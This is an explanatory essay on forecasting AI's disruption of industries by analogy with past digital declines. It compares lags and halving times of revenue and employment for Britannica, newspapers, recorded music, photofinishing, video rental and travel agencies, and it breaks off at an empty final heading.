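# Using past digital industry collapses to forecast how fast AI will disrupt sectors

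## The forecasting problem and its terms

Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, journalists and executives have tried to estimate how soon generative AI will cut into knowledge and creative work. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. A common forecasting method is historical analogy. The forecaster takes an industry that the internet shrank, usually newspapers, recorded music or video rental, works out how long the decline took, and applies that timing to an industry now facing AI. The result is a forecast of sector disruption, meaning a lasting fall in an established industry's revenue or employment because customers move to a new technology.

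In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, the economics writer Joseph Politano (2026) starts from the loss of more than 200,000 American jobs in creative industries over four years, and looks to the music business around 2000 for what could come next. People were using the file-sharing service Napster to download $15 albums for free. The band Metallica and the record industry's trade association sued and won, and Napster went bankrupt, but the copying continued. Piracy pushed down the price anyone could charge for a song, until Spotify and Apple Music could offer nearly everything for a monthly fee of about what one Metallica album had cost. Musicians came to depend more on concerts, and recordings increasingly served to advertise those concerts.

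Politano is cautious about how much of the present decline to blame on AI, because media firms keep quiet about their use of it, and Hollywood mergers, offshoring and the rise of social media creators also reduce employment. The clearest evidence Politano finds is that every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows. This suggests that AI plays a part, though social media could produce much the same pattern by taking the audience's time. Politano uses the music story for a separate purpose, to show a sequence of free copies, falling prices and a new way to earn a living. That sequence alone is not enough to forecast a date.

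### From a start date to a halving date

Stated precisely, the question is this: given the date on which a substitute became available to the public, in what year will the old sector's revenue or employment have fallen by half? The start date is the date of that first public availability. The lag is the number of years from the start date to the old industry's peak, and the halving time is the number of years from the peak until revenue or employment has fallen by half. So:

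halving date = start date + lag + halving time

Suppose a substitute goes on sale in 2000, the old industry's revenue peaks in 2004, and revenue falls to half its peak in 2012. The lag is four years and the halving time is eight. Employment has its own lag and halving time, which may differ from those for revenue.

A forecast by analogy takes the start date from the present and the other two numbers from past cases, which are called the reference class. A reference class of only collapsed industries can inform a guess about how fast a collapse runs, but not about how likely one is, because it leaves out the industries that survived.

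A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before revenue or employment does, so it might reveal the peak early. The adjustment path is the course firms and workers take after the decline begins, as they shrink, change or move. Musicians, for example, turned to touring.

### Four events, years apart

When AI "replaces" an occupation, at least four separate events occur: the technology becomes able to do the task, people start using it, buyers stop paying for the old product, and workers lose their jobs. Forecasters often treat these as one event.

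Diffusion is the spread of a technology through people and firms over time. Substitution is narrower and occurs when buyers use the new product in place of the old one. A teenager who downloaded an album he would never have bought added to Napster's diffusion without reducing the record label's sales. Displacement is the loss of paid work because a technology now does it. It excludes jobs that disappear in a merger or move to a cheaper country.

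Encyclopaedia Britannica's decline shows how many years can separate these events. In 1981 the company offered an electronic version to business users of Lexis-Nexis, an information retrieval service, so a computer could already deliver the encyclopedia without the books. Britannica declined to offer that version to schools, libraries or individuals, as Govindarajan and Kopallé (2002) recount in *Encyclopædia Britannica, Inc. (A)*, a teaching case from Dartmouth's business school. Families kept buying printed sets at $1,500 to $2,000, and revenue reached a record $650 million in 1990. In 1993 Microsoft released Encarta, a CD-ROM encyclopedia that sold for less than $100 and that many computer makers gave to their customers.

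By 1996 sales had fallen to half their 1990 level, according to the timeline in a companion case, *Encyclopædia Britannica (C)* (2002). Backus and Cabral (2001), in *Britannica and Encarta*, put 1996 sales at around $325 million. That year, fifteen years after the first electronic version, the company disbanded its door-to-door sales force, which had numbered 2,300 in 1989.

Encyclopedia salespeople lost their jobs when a disc replaced the heavy, expensive books they sold in people's homes. *Britannica Gives In and Gets Online* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) reported that the company had 350 employees left, nearly 200 of them in editorial jobs. A forecaster who asked in 1981 whether computers could write encyclopedia articles would have overlooked the sales jobs.

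Britannica was one firm and not a sector, so its timing is no basis for a forecast. It does show how much depends on the choice of start date:

| Start date chosen | Lag to the 1990 peak | Years from start to the 1996 halving | Same interval counted from November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981: electronic version for Lexis-Nexis business users | 9 years | 15 | late 2037 |
| 1989: Britannica's sister title, Compton's Encyclopedia, on CD-ROM for schools and libraries | 1 year | 7 | late 2029 |
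| 1993: Encarta on home computers | minus 3 years | 3 | late 2025 |

The halving time is six years in every row, but the lag varies, which moves the forecast by twelve years. Encarta best fits the definition of a start date because it was the first of the three products that an ordinary household could easily get. Yet it gives a negative lag, because revenue peaked before Encarta arrived. The Los Angeles Times puts the peak in 1989, which makes the gap a year longer. The dates alone don't show whether something else had already begun to draw buyers away or the earlier electronic products mattered more than their small markets suggest.

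The same choice of start date arises for AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares AI with earlier technologies at the same stage, counting from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI produced in 2019. By that count, 45 percent of employed adults were using generative AI for their jobs after seven years, and the internet took about as long to reach the same level. If the count starts with ChatGPT in November 2022, AI reached 45 percent in roughly three and a half years, so the same data make it look twice as fast as the internet. November 2022 is the better start date if the criterion is public availability, since few people outside the field ever used GPT-2, but a forecaster who uses that date should also date the old substitute from when it became available to the general public.

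### What exposure measures

Much research on AI and jobs measures exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that researchers observe it doing. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) treats a task as exposed if access to a current AI system could at least halve the time needed to do it at equivalent quality. Its index separates tasks that a general-purpose system can handle directly from those that need additional software, integration into the firm's systems, or the ability to process images. It weights tasks by their approximate share of working time, then calibrates its ratings against usage data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

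A translator who spends half of her working time on tasks that pass the threshold has an exposure score of 50 percent. If she uses AI for all of those tasks, it frees at least a quarter of her hours. Her employer might then cut staff by a quarter, lower prices, or take on more translation, but her exposure score is the same in each case. *Who Counts as Exposed?* therefore treats exposure as distinct from both adoption and labour-market outcomes.

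That distinction often gets lost in news coverage of a paper. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, estimate that AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7 percent of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. Computing and technology, where adoption is already visible, account for 2.2 percent. They compare their index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows the places at risk but not when an earthquake will happen. Smith (2025), in *MIT report*, covered the study for Fortune under a headline that AI "can already replace" nearly 12 percent of the US workforce. The headline presents a share of wages as a share of workers, and technical capability as replacement. Smith's article does include the caveat that the figure doesn't predict job losses on a set timetable, but people who read only the headline may mistake a measure of what AI can do for a forecast of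 who will lose their jobs.

*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, lists factors that affect how many years pass between AI becoming capable of work and displacing workers: costs, complementary investment, the firm's available data, governance constraints, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance, and whether the output is good enough for whoever uses it next. Firms may also reorganise around the technology, needing fewer people in some support functions and more in checking and integration. An occupation's exposure score reflects very little of this.

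The same confusion affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it transforms society, and notes that computer scientists typically forecast when it first exists. So an AI researcher who gives an early date and a labour economist who gives a late one may not disagree, because they may be forecasting different events.

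The paper notes that sector-wide productivity gains in manufacturing came two to four decades after initial adoption of an earlier technology, but warns against assuming that AI will take as long. Companies can distribute software through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch, and sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment. These are good reasons to expect people to use AI soon after it becomes capable, but weaker evidence that lost revenue will quickly follow, since a person can try a chatbot in an afternoon and keep paying for the old product for years.

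### Which property carries the comparison

Even with the events separated and the start date fixed, the forecaster still needs a reason to think that the old timing applies. In *AI is (not) the new*, a workshop paper from Google Research, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) criticise "gestalt analogies", which compare one whole technology with another, as when people call AI the new printing press, electricity or steam power. Such comparisons suggest a large change but leave open which property of the old technology is supposed to recur. Someone who invokes the printing press might mean how widely it spread texts, the damage it did to established authorities, or the speed of the cultural change. Qadri and colleagues worry mainly about regulators who design rules around the wrong property, but a forecaster who makes the same mistake can get the date wrong.

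They propose describing each technology by three coordinates:

- **Site:** the area of human practice in which the technology intervenes. The telegraph shortened the time between event and report when newspapers used it, and reorganised commodity trading when merchants did.
- **Governing logic:** the principle by which the technology organises what it handles at that site. A library catalogue works by pointing; it directs the reader to a source and stays separate from it.
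- **Technical mechanism:** the concrete operation that carries out the logic. The index at the back of a book, the card catalogue and PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links, all point to sources through very different mechanisms.

A language model can share the catalogue's site, since people use both to find things out, but its logic is inference. It produces a probable answer from statistical patterns in its training text, and the reader may never see a source. An encyclopedia's logic is editorial authority, meaning that identifiable people decide what to include and are accountable for it, whereas a language model's summary reflects what was common in its training data.

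The coordinates also clarify the Britannica case. Encarta took its articles largely from Funk & Wagnalls, a printed encyclopedia sold in supermarkets, so it kept its rival's editorial logic and changed the mechanism from paper to disc. A chatbot can answer the same school questions, but it changes both the editorial logic and the mechanism. The two cases share a site, but anyone who uses Britannica's decline to date the effect of chatbots on reference publishing needs to argue that the comparison holds despite the other differences.

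Qadri and colleagues then divide the consequences of a technology into structural ones, which follow from the mechanism itself, and contingent ones, which depend on choices and institutions. The end of hand-copying errors was a structural consequence of printing, which could produce thousands of identical copies. The fracture of the Catholic Church was contingent because it also required translations into everyday languages and local princes willing to protect the reformers.

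Their subject is culture and governance, and they do not discuss how fast industries decline, but their division can be applied to that question. Britannica's sales halved in six years. One cause, the low cost of copying an encyclopedia onto a disc, follows from the mechanism. Other causes of the speed were decisions. Microsoft earned its money from Windows, as the Los Angeles Times explained, and could afford to have Encarta pre-installed on millions of computers for almost nothing. It had first approached Britannica for a licence, but the talks failed; a Britannica spokesman recalled the fear that a CD-ROM would reduce direct sales. If Microsoft had charged $500 for Encarta, or if Britannica had agreed to the licence, the halving time would probably have been different even with the same discs and drives.

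An analogy therefore supports a forecast of speed only if the property that set the speed in the old case is also present in the new one. If that property was structural, the forecaster has to show that the new technology's mechanism has the same effect. If it was contingent, the forecaster has to find a matching decision or institution today. In Britannica's case, that would be a seller that profits from something else and can give the substitute away. Applying this test to Politano's comparison requires knowing what set the pace in music. If it was the free copying of finished recordings, the history of file sharing is relevant to illustrators or screenwriters only to the extent that buyers accept AI output in place of finished human work. If the pace depended more on how long the labels took to license a legal alternative, today's copyright disputes deserve more attention than the quality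 of the models.

The spread of past halving times could serve as a forecast, even with the causes unknown, if there were enough past cases and good reason to think the next one would resemble them. Insurers can set premiums without knowing why each house burned down because they have thousands of houses and good grounds for thinking that next year's fires will resemble last year's. A forecaster of AI disruption has only a handful of industries, most of them hit by the same technology within about twenty years of one another. Treating the next case as one more draw from that set assumes that whatever governed the speed then still governs it now, which is what the test is meant to check.

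Passing the test is still not enough to forecast a date. Both cases can share a property that is much stronger in one of them, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single history which of several causes set the pace. Qadri and colleagues concede that even the line between structural and contingent properties is open to dispute. Their example is the opacity of generative AI. It may be unavoidable in systems built from statistical patterns on this scale, or it may persist because companies have chosen not to publish their training data or fund research to make the models easier to inspect.

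## Newspapers, music, film, video rental and travel agencies: five timelines

In the United States, newspapers, recorded music, photographic film, video rental and travel agencies all lost customers to the internet or to digital devices. The industry-wide records are longer than Britannica's, and most are official. The lag and halving time differ by industry, and often differ between revenue and employment within an industry.

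The halving date is the first year in which revenue or employment is below half its peak, and because the data are annual, it could be off by about a year. Revenue is not adjusted for inflation, and prices rose throughout the period, so real revenue fell faster than these figures show. Employment in some of these industries peaked well before they had a digital rival, so for them the time to halving is counted from the highest year after the start date. The start dates are the least certain part of the timelines because most of the substitutes arrived in stages.

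### Newspapers

Newspapers sold advertising space to businesses and copies to readers, and only advertising revenue collapsed. According to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023), it peaked at $49.4 billion in 2005, fell nearly 48 percent to $25.8 billion by 2010, and first dropped below half its peak in 2013, a halving time of eight years. Circulation revenue, from subscriptions and single copies, was $10.7 billion in 2005 and $11.6 billion in 2022. Combined advertising and circulation revenue did not halve until 2016.

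The best start date is probably 1995, because the early online job boards and the free listings service Craigslist appeared at about that time. The lag is therefore ten years, during which advertising revenue grew by more than a third.

Classified advertising suffered most. *The Media Landscape*, part of a 2011 report by the US Federal Communications Commission, puts newspapers' classified revenue at $19.6 billion in 2000 and $5.6 billion in 2010, a fall of 71 percent. The Kansas City Star charged $22.95 for a garage-sale ad, at least $79 for an apartment ad and at least $419 for a job ad. Craigslist ran the same ads in Kansas City for free. Other advertisers moved to Google or to specialist sites for jobs, cars and homes. Between 2005 and 2010, newspapers' annual revenue from online advertising rose by about $1 billion, while their annual revenue from print advertising fell by $24.6 billion.

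Craigslist can't be the whole explanation. Over the decade, revenue fell 91 percent for job ads and 78 percent for car ads, but only 6 percent for smaller items and services, the category that includes garage sales. The choice of years also exaggerates the effect on job ads, because employers were hiring heavily in 2000 and had few vacancies to advertise anywhere in 2010.

The recession of December 2007 to June 2009 explains much of the timing of the decline in newspaper advertising. About three-quarters of the advertising revenue lost between 2005 and 2010 disappeared in 2008 and 2009. Retail advertising, which had no free substitute as direct as Craigslist, fell 24 percent in 2009. But total advertising revenue had already dropped 8 percent in 2007. At that rate, it would have halved by 2015, only two years later than it did.

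Newspaper advertising revenue fell 9 percent in the 2001 recession but reached a new record by 2005. It never recovered from the 2008–09 recession, and it fell by almost half between 2012 and 2019, while the economy was growing. This suggests that the second recession hastened losses that were coming anyway.

Debt determined which companies failed first. Newspaper chains had borrowed heavily to buy other papers. Several papers that still made money, including the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Minneapolis Star Tribune, went bankrupt because their profits did not cover their loan payments. Small-town papers had fewer competitors for local advertising, and the smallest dailies lost less between 2004 and 2008 than the large ones.

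Newsroom jobs disappeared more slowly than advertising, taking thirteen years to halve. Pew Research Center's *Employment in newspaper newsrooms* counts 74,410 reporters, editors, photographers and camera operators in 2006, 55,260 in 2010 and 34,950 in 2019, the first year below half the 2006 figure. Pew's series begins in 2004 and could miss an earlier peak, but probably not a much higher one. A separate census of daily papers, cited in *The Media Landscape*, found about 56,900 full-time journalists at the 1989 peak and about 55,000 in 2006.

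Publishers could cut staff more slowly than they lost advertising, partly because readers kept paying and partly because profits had been unusually high to begin with. The industry's cash flow margins averaged 29 percent in the late 1990s.

Employment across all of newspaper publishing, including printers and sales staff, peaked at 457,800 in June 1990 and first fell below half of that nearly 22 years later, in March 2012, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. The internet cannot explain the first several years of this decline. The industry cut about 7 percent of its jobs during the 1990s while its advertising revenue rose by half. *The Media Landscape* attributes the loss of journalism jobs in that decade partly to owners who wanted even higher margins.

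The recession sped up newspaper job losses, according to the same monthly figures. Newspapers shed 7 percent of their jobs in the two years to January 2008, 23 percent in the next two, and between 10 and 12 percent in each two-year period after that until 2016. Job losses slowed when the recession ended but remained faster than before it.

By 2022 newspaper advertising brought in $9.8 billion, about a fifth of its peak, and nearly half of that was digital. Circulation had brought in more than advertising since 2020. Some news jobs moved elsewhere. Pew Research Center found that newsroom employment fell 57 percent at newspapers between 2008 and 2020, but 26 percent across newspapers, broadcasters and websites combined.

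### Recorded music

Napster launched in June 1999, the year American recorded-music revenue peaked, so the lag between launch and peak is zero years. The record companies sued Napster that December, and Metallica sued in April 2000.

Napster's servers held only an index of the songs on its users' computers, and the users copied files directly from one another. Napster compared its service to the video recorder, which the Supreme Court had allowed in 1984 even though customers could use it to infringe copyright. In February 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that file sharing had lawful uses, but it found that Napster was probably liable because the company knew of specific infringing files, could have blocked access to them, and had a financial interest in the traffic they attracted. The resulting injunction required Napster to block the songs that the labels identified. Napster shut down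 its service in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in 2002, before the labels' case reached a full trial.

The injunction worked against Napster because Napster ran a central index. Successors such as Kazaa and the Gnutella network had no central index, so courts had no single server to shut down. Politano likens the labels' pursuit of illegal uploads to whac-a-mole. The courts closed Napster about two years after its launch, but music revenue kept falling for more than a decade afterwards.

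The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade body, valued sales at retail prices for decades. By that measure, US recorded music revenue peaked at about $14.6 billion in 1999 and fell below half that in 2010, to about $7 billion, a halving time of eleven years. Revenue had fallen by roughly a quarter by 2007, and it fell by almost as many dollars again over the next three years. The recession probably explains some of that acceleration, but it can't explain why revenue stayed at or a little below $7 billion until 2015, well into the recovery.

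Connection speeds help explain why the decline took so long. In 1999 most American homes with internet access used a telephone modem, which took roughly ten minutes to download a four-megabyte song. A one-megabit broadband line took about half a minute. People could play the files on a home computer without buying a new device, but downloading whole albums was tedious until listeners had broadband.

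The labels' licensing decisions also mattered. Apple's iTunes Store opened in 2003 and sold single songs for 99 cents, so a customer who wanted one track no longer had to buy a $15 album. Some of the lost revenue must therefore have gone to a legal substitute that the labels had approved. Spotify launched in Europe in 2008 but did not reach the United States until July 2011.

Revenue then recovered through paid subscriptions, reaching a record $11.5 billion in 2025 (RIAA, 2026). RIAA's *Paid Subscriptions Reach $6.4 Billion, 55.3% of Total US Revenue* (2026) counts 106.5 million paying accounts. RIAA has switched from retail to wholesale values, so the 2025 total is not comparable with the 1999 peak (Music Business Worldwide, *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025*, 2026). At retail value, revenue was about $17.7 billion in 2024.

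Before adjusting for inflation, the music industry's retail revenue has regained its CD-era level, contrary to what Politano writes. However, consumer prices nearly doubled between 1999 and 2024, so after inflation revenue was still about a third below its peak. These figures exclude what musicians earn from touring.

Employment in sound recording has no comparable timeline because it never fell to half its 1999 level. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* puts it at 43,000 in 1999, 23,900 in 2013 and 42,000 in 2024. The series includes self-employed people and jumps implausibly from 26,200 in 2008 to 42,800 in 2009, so the low point deserves little weight. BloombergQuint's *'Peak TV' Might Also Mean Peak Employment in Hollywood*, also using Bureau figures, reports a fall of almost 40 percent between 2001 and 2019, compared with 19 percent in the series that includes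 the self-employed. The steeper figure probably covers only payroll employees, in which case some of the difference may be people who kept working in music without a staff job.

### Photographic film

Digital cameras that households could afford reached American shops in the mid-1990s, so 1995 is a reasonable start date. The accounts of Eastman Kodak, the dominant American film company, are a poor guide to what followed. Kodak reported photography sales of $10.2 billion in 2000, $9.0 billion in 2002 and $9.2 billion in 2003. These figures combine film with digital products, so growth in one could conceal a fall in the other.

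Photofinishing, the business of developing film and printing the pictures, is a better measure. Its revenue peaked at $3.86 billion in 1999 and fell below half of that in 2008, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for Photofinishing, Establishments Subject to Federal Income Tax, Employer Firms*. The lag is four years and the halving time is nine. Most of the fall came after 2002, when revenue was still within 1 percent of the peak. By 2006 it had dropped 47 percent.

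Kodak saw the change coming but expected it to be gradual. It estimated that digital cameras had reduced growth in American consumer film sales by about 3 percent in 2002 and would reduce it by 4 to 5 percent in 2003. In 2003 its chief executive, Daniel Carp, said people were taking up digital photography faster than a year earlier, according to WhatTheyThink, a printing-industry news site. Photofinishing revenue fell 6 percent in 2003, 16 percent in 2004 and 20 percent in 2005.

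Kodak attributed its weak 2002 sales partly to the economic slump and to a poor year for travel, since people take many of their photographs on trips. Those explanations became harder to defend as the economy recovered and photofinishing fell faster.

The speed of film's decline probably depended on how quickly households bought digital cameras. A household could keep using its film camera for years, but once it bought a digital one it had little reason to buy film again. Kodak found that the switch was fastest in Japan, followed by the United States and then Western Europe. In 2002 its sales were still growing by 25 percent in China and 20 percent in Russia.

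The 2008 recession also matters least for film. By 2007, photofinishing revenue was already more than 47 percent below its peak and needed to fall only slightly further to halve. Kodak reported that the recession significantly reduced its revenue, but by then the company also sold printing equipment to businesses, which had their own reasons to cut spending.

Photofinishing jobs disappeared faster than the revenue. Employment fell from 75,200 in 1998 to 31,900 in 2005, a halving time of seven years, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Other Services (Except Public Administration)*. Counting from the slightly higher peak of 82,100 in 1988 would give seventeen years, but that peak came before consumer digital cameras. Revenue per job roughly tripled between 1999 and 2015, although the two series do not cover exactly the same firms. Some of the remaining revenue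 came from printing digital pictures, which customers could order at self-service kiosks, so these figures understate how far film itself fell.

At the end of 2004, Kodak had 54,800 employees and was partway through a plan to cut its 2003 headcount by a quarter. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2012 (Martin and de la Merced, *Bankrupt, Kodak Vows To Rebound*, New York Times, 2012). Photofinishing recovered slightly in the early 2010s, then shrank again, to $991 million in revenue in 2022 and 6,700 jobs in 2024.

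### Video rental

Video rental shops lost customers in stages. Netflix began renting DVDs by post in 1998, Redbox and other companies put rental kiosks in supermarkets during the mid-2000s, and Netflix introduced streaming in January 2007. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for Video Tape and Disc Rental, All Establishments, Employer Firms* shows that revenue peaked at $10.3 billion in 2004 and first fell below half that level in 2011. If 1998 is the start date, the lag before revenue peaked was six years, and the halving time after the peak was seven years.

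24/7 Wall St.'s *Video Rental Is America's Most Quickly Dying Industry* (2016) attributes the loss of rental jobs largely to streaming and on-demand viewing. This explanation fits the later years better than the earlier ones. Revenue fell 10 percent between 2004 and 2007, when hardly anyone could stream a film, and 47 percent over the next four years. A forecaster who used 2007 as the start date would get a lag of minus three years, as with Encarta. The Census category may also include some postal and kiosk rentals, in which case the shops declined sooner than the total.

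Streaming needed faster connections. A four-gigabyte film would have taken more than six days to download over a telephone modem, which helps explain why file sharing hurt record shops years before streaming hurt video shops. Streaming also required licences, whereas American law allows the owner of a DVD to rent it out without the studio's permission. Netflix had few titles online at first, and in 2008 it made a deal with the cable channel Starz that added about 2,500.

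The recession overlapped with the start of streaming, so their effects are hard to separate. But rental revenue had held steady through the 2001 recession, and its steepest fall between 2007 and the halving date was 19 percent in 2011, two years after the later recession ended. This suggests the recession was a secondary cause.

Blockbuster, the largest chain, also had less money to respond to the decline because of debt it had chosen to take on. In 2004, when it was separating from its parent company Viacom, it borrowed to pay its shareholders a special dividend of about $905 million. Blockbuster once had more than 9,000 stores. It went bankrupt in 2010, was sold to the satellite broadcaster DISH in 2011, and its last 300 or so stores closed a few years later, according to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine.

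Video rental employment peaked in 1999, five years before revenue. The yearly changes in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Real Estate and Rental and Leasing* compound to a fall of 11 percent by 2004 and almost exactly half by 2009, a halving time of ten years. The largest yearly drop, 39 percent, came in 2011, as the large chains closed stores.

Video rental is the only one of the five industries that has nearly disappeared. By 2022 its revenue had fallen to $662 million, 94 percent below its peak. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industries with employment decreases from 2000 to 2024* (2025) lists 163,483 jobs in the industry in 2000 and 2,695 in 2024.

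### Travel agencies

Expedia and Travelocity began selling flights to the public over the web in 1996. Travel agency employment peaked a year later at 191,600 and took thirteen years to fall below half that level, reaching 92,600 in 2010, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services*.

The web made it easier for airlines to do without travel agents, but the changes airlines made to their contracts with agencies did as much as the websites to set the pace. Airlines had traditionally paid an agency about 10 percent of the fare. Delta capped that commission in 1995, before either website had opened, and other airlines followed. After further cuts, the large American carriers stopped paying standard commissions in 2002. Agents who had been free to travellers now had to charge them a fee, just as travellers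 were learning to book for themselves.

Travel agency employment fell mostly in two steps. Agencies lost 52,300 jobs between 2000 and 2003, a period that includes a recession, the attacks of September 2001 and the end of commissions. They lost another 28,500 between 2008 and 2010. These five years account for about four-fifths of the jobs lost between the peak and the date when employment had halved. In the five years between the two steps, when online booking was spreading and the economy was growing, employment fell only 9 percent.

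If employment had kept falling at that slower rate after 2008, it would have halved in about 2020. The recession therefore brought the date forward by about ten years, compared with perhaps two for newspaper advertising. Without the recession, employment might not have halved at all before the pandemic, because it rose again after 2010 and reached 107,300 in 2017. This is the least certain of the halving dates here.

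The U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for Travel Agencies, All Establishments, Employer Firms* shows that travel agency revenue fell 19 percent between 2000 and 2002 and had passed its old level by 2007. By 2019 it had grown to $33 billion, nearly three times the 2000 figure, with 42 percent fewer workers. Revenue never halved, even when the pandemic cut it by 48 percent in 2020.

The most likely explanation is that the Census category includes online agencies, so a booking that moved from a high-street agent to a website stayed in the same total. Some online business may instead be counted in a neighbouring category. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for All Other Travel Arrangement and Reservation Services* shows growth of 70 percent between 1998 and 2006, against 3 percent for travel agencies. In either case, travel agency revenue is a poor measure of what happened to traditional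 agents, and a forecaster who relied on it would conclude that the internet had done the industry little harm.

Employment among the remaining agents stood at 93,800 in 2025, about the same as in 2010, and was fairly steady in between except during the pandemic.

### The spread of halving times

| Industry | Start date | Revenue peak and lag | Revenue halving time | Employment peak and lag | Employment halving time | Latest position |
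|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers (advertising; newsroom jobs) | 1995 | 2005; 10 years | 8 years | 2006; 11 years | 13 years | Advertising down 80% by 2022; newsroom jobs down 59% by 2020 |
| Recorded music | 1999 | 1999; none | 11 years | No clear peak | Did not halve | Revenue at a record before inflation; jobs in 2024 close to their 1999 level |
| Film (photofinishing) | 1995 | 1999; 4 years | 9 years | 1998; 3 years | 7 years | Revenue down 74% by 2022; jobs down 91% by 2024 |
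| Video rental | 1998 | 2004; 6 years | 7 years | 1999; 1 year | 10 years | Revenue down 94% by 2022; jobs down 99% by 2025 |
| Travel agencies | 1996 | No lasting fall | Did not halve | 1997; 1 year | 13 years | Revenue three times its 2000 level in 2022; jobs down 51% by 2025 |

Video rental revenue and photofinishing jobs halved fastest, in seven years, while newsroom and travel agency jobs took longest, at thirteen. For revenue alone, the range was seven to eleven years, with music the slowest. These ranges exclude music employment and travel agency revenue, which never halved. Counting from all-time peaks would make newspaper publishing as a whole the slowest case, at nearly 22 years.

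For revenue, the lag varied more than the halving time, from zero in music to ten years in newspaper advertising. Part of that variation comes from the choice of start dates, but those dates would have to move by several years to close the gap.

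## Which signals moved first

In the industries whose revenue collapsed, revenue peaked zero to ten years after the substitute arrived. A forecaster who knows when the substitute arrived therefore still needs a leading indicator to tell how soon revenue will start to fall.

The strongest evidence on the order of events comes from Craigslist. It opened its local sites gradually, so for several years some newspapers faced a free competitor for classified ads while similar newspapers elsewhere did not.

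### Craigslist's arrival, county by county

In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (2021), Djourelova, Durante and Martin followed more than 1,500 American dailies from 1995 to 2010. Craigslist served only the San Francisco Bay Area until 2000, then reached 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008. The economists measured how each newspaper's staff, content and circulation changed after a Craigslist site opened in its home county. They compared this with the change over the same years at newspapers in counties without a site.

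The comparison would be misleading if Craigslist had chosen places where newspapers were already failing. It opened earlier in populous counties and in those with more internet providers, but once the economists controlled for both, the opening date had no detectable relation to the local paper's circulation or staff size. Craigslist also made little effort to maximise profits, so it is less likely to have timed its openings to exploit weak newspapers.

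A further comparison separates the loss of classified ads from the internet's other effects on newspapers. Newspapers that employed a classified advertising manager before Craigslist arrived gave about 35 percent more pages to classifieds than similar papers without one. If Craigslist hurt newspapers by taking those ads, these papers should have suffered most.

After Craigslist opened, the average newspaper listed 1.2 fewer jobs in the industry's yearbook, a drop of about 6 percent. The drop was about 14 percent at papers that relied on classifieds, with no clear change at the others. The yearbook lists mainly managers and editors, about 21 per paper, so these percentages do not describe the whole workforce.

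Newspapers cut the largest share of positions among advertising managers, but they also cut editors, especially those who covered politics. Sports and entertainment editors largely kept their jobs. At papers that relied on classifieds, the number of articles mentioning the state's members of Congress and congressional candidates fell by around 30 percent. Coverage of national party leaders, which a paper can buy from a wire service, held steady. Circulation per resident fell by about 4 percent.

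Craigslist had no measurable effect on the number of newspapers in a county or the number of pages they printed, so anyone who judged the industry's health by those measures would have missed the damage.

The timing of these effects is less precise than their size. Visits to Craigslist rose as soon as a local site opened and kept rising. Newspaper staffing showed no unusual decline in the five years before the site opened, but staffing losses grew over the four years after. Circulation losses also grew over time, and annual data cannot show whether editors left before readers did.

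Djourelova and colleagues infer that order from who stopped reading. They used surveys from before the expansion to identify the kinds of people who mostly read general news and the kinds who mostly read classifieds. The fall in readership came entirely from the news readers. If people had cancelled because they could find the ads online, the classifieds readers should have left first. This is good evidence that worse coverage drove readers away, though the news readers may have had other reasons to leave. The economists checked for one obvious reason, a move to online news, and found no matching rise in online reading.

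### From classified rates to display rates

Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, used the same gradual expansion to study prices. In their account, a newspaper sells to three groups: readers, classified advertisers, and businesses that buy display ads next to the articles. Publishers keep subscriptions cheap because every extra reader makes the advertising space more valuable. When classified advertisers leave, an extra reader brings in less money, so the publisher raises the subscription price. Some readers then cancel, and display ads reach fewer people and sell for less.

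The final estimates fit that sequence. At newspapers that relied on classifieds, classified rates fell 20.7 percent, subscription prices rose 3.3 percent, circulation fell 4.4 percent and display rates fell 3.1 percent, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*. The published paper, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, estimates that buyers of classified ads saved $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007, in year-2000 dollars. That is about $0.6 billion a year, whereas newspapers' annual classified revenue was $14 billion lower in 2010 than in 2000. Savings and lost revenue are different measures, but the gap is another reason to think Craigslist was only one of several causes of the decline.

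The two research teams disagree about whether subscription prices rose. Djourelova and colleagues, who had more complete data, found no significant increase, so they favor thinner political coverage as the explanation for the lost readers. Both teams treat the loss of classified advertising as the first step in the decline. To some extent they had to, since Craigslist carried neither news nor display ads and could hardly have hurt newspapers in any other way.

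Classified rates would still have been hard to use as a signal. In the 2010 version of the study, the average newspaper did not change its classified rates after Craigslist arrived. The fall appeared only when the researchers separated the papers that relied on classifieds from those that did not. Even with 962 newspapers and data up to 2006, the result was statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. A forecaster in 2003, when Craigslist had opened in about 30 American cities, would have had much less data.

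Publishers were better placed to see the decline early. In a revised version of their paper, Seamans and Zhu (2011) counted classified pages at eleven randomly chosen newspapers and found a perceptible drop in the quarters after Craigslist opened. An advertising manager could have made the same count for their own newspaper two or more years before national advertising revenue peaked in 2005.

### Prices, commissions, customers and jobs

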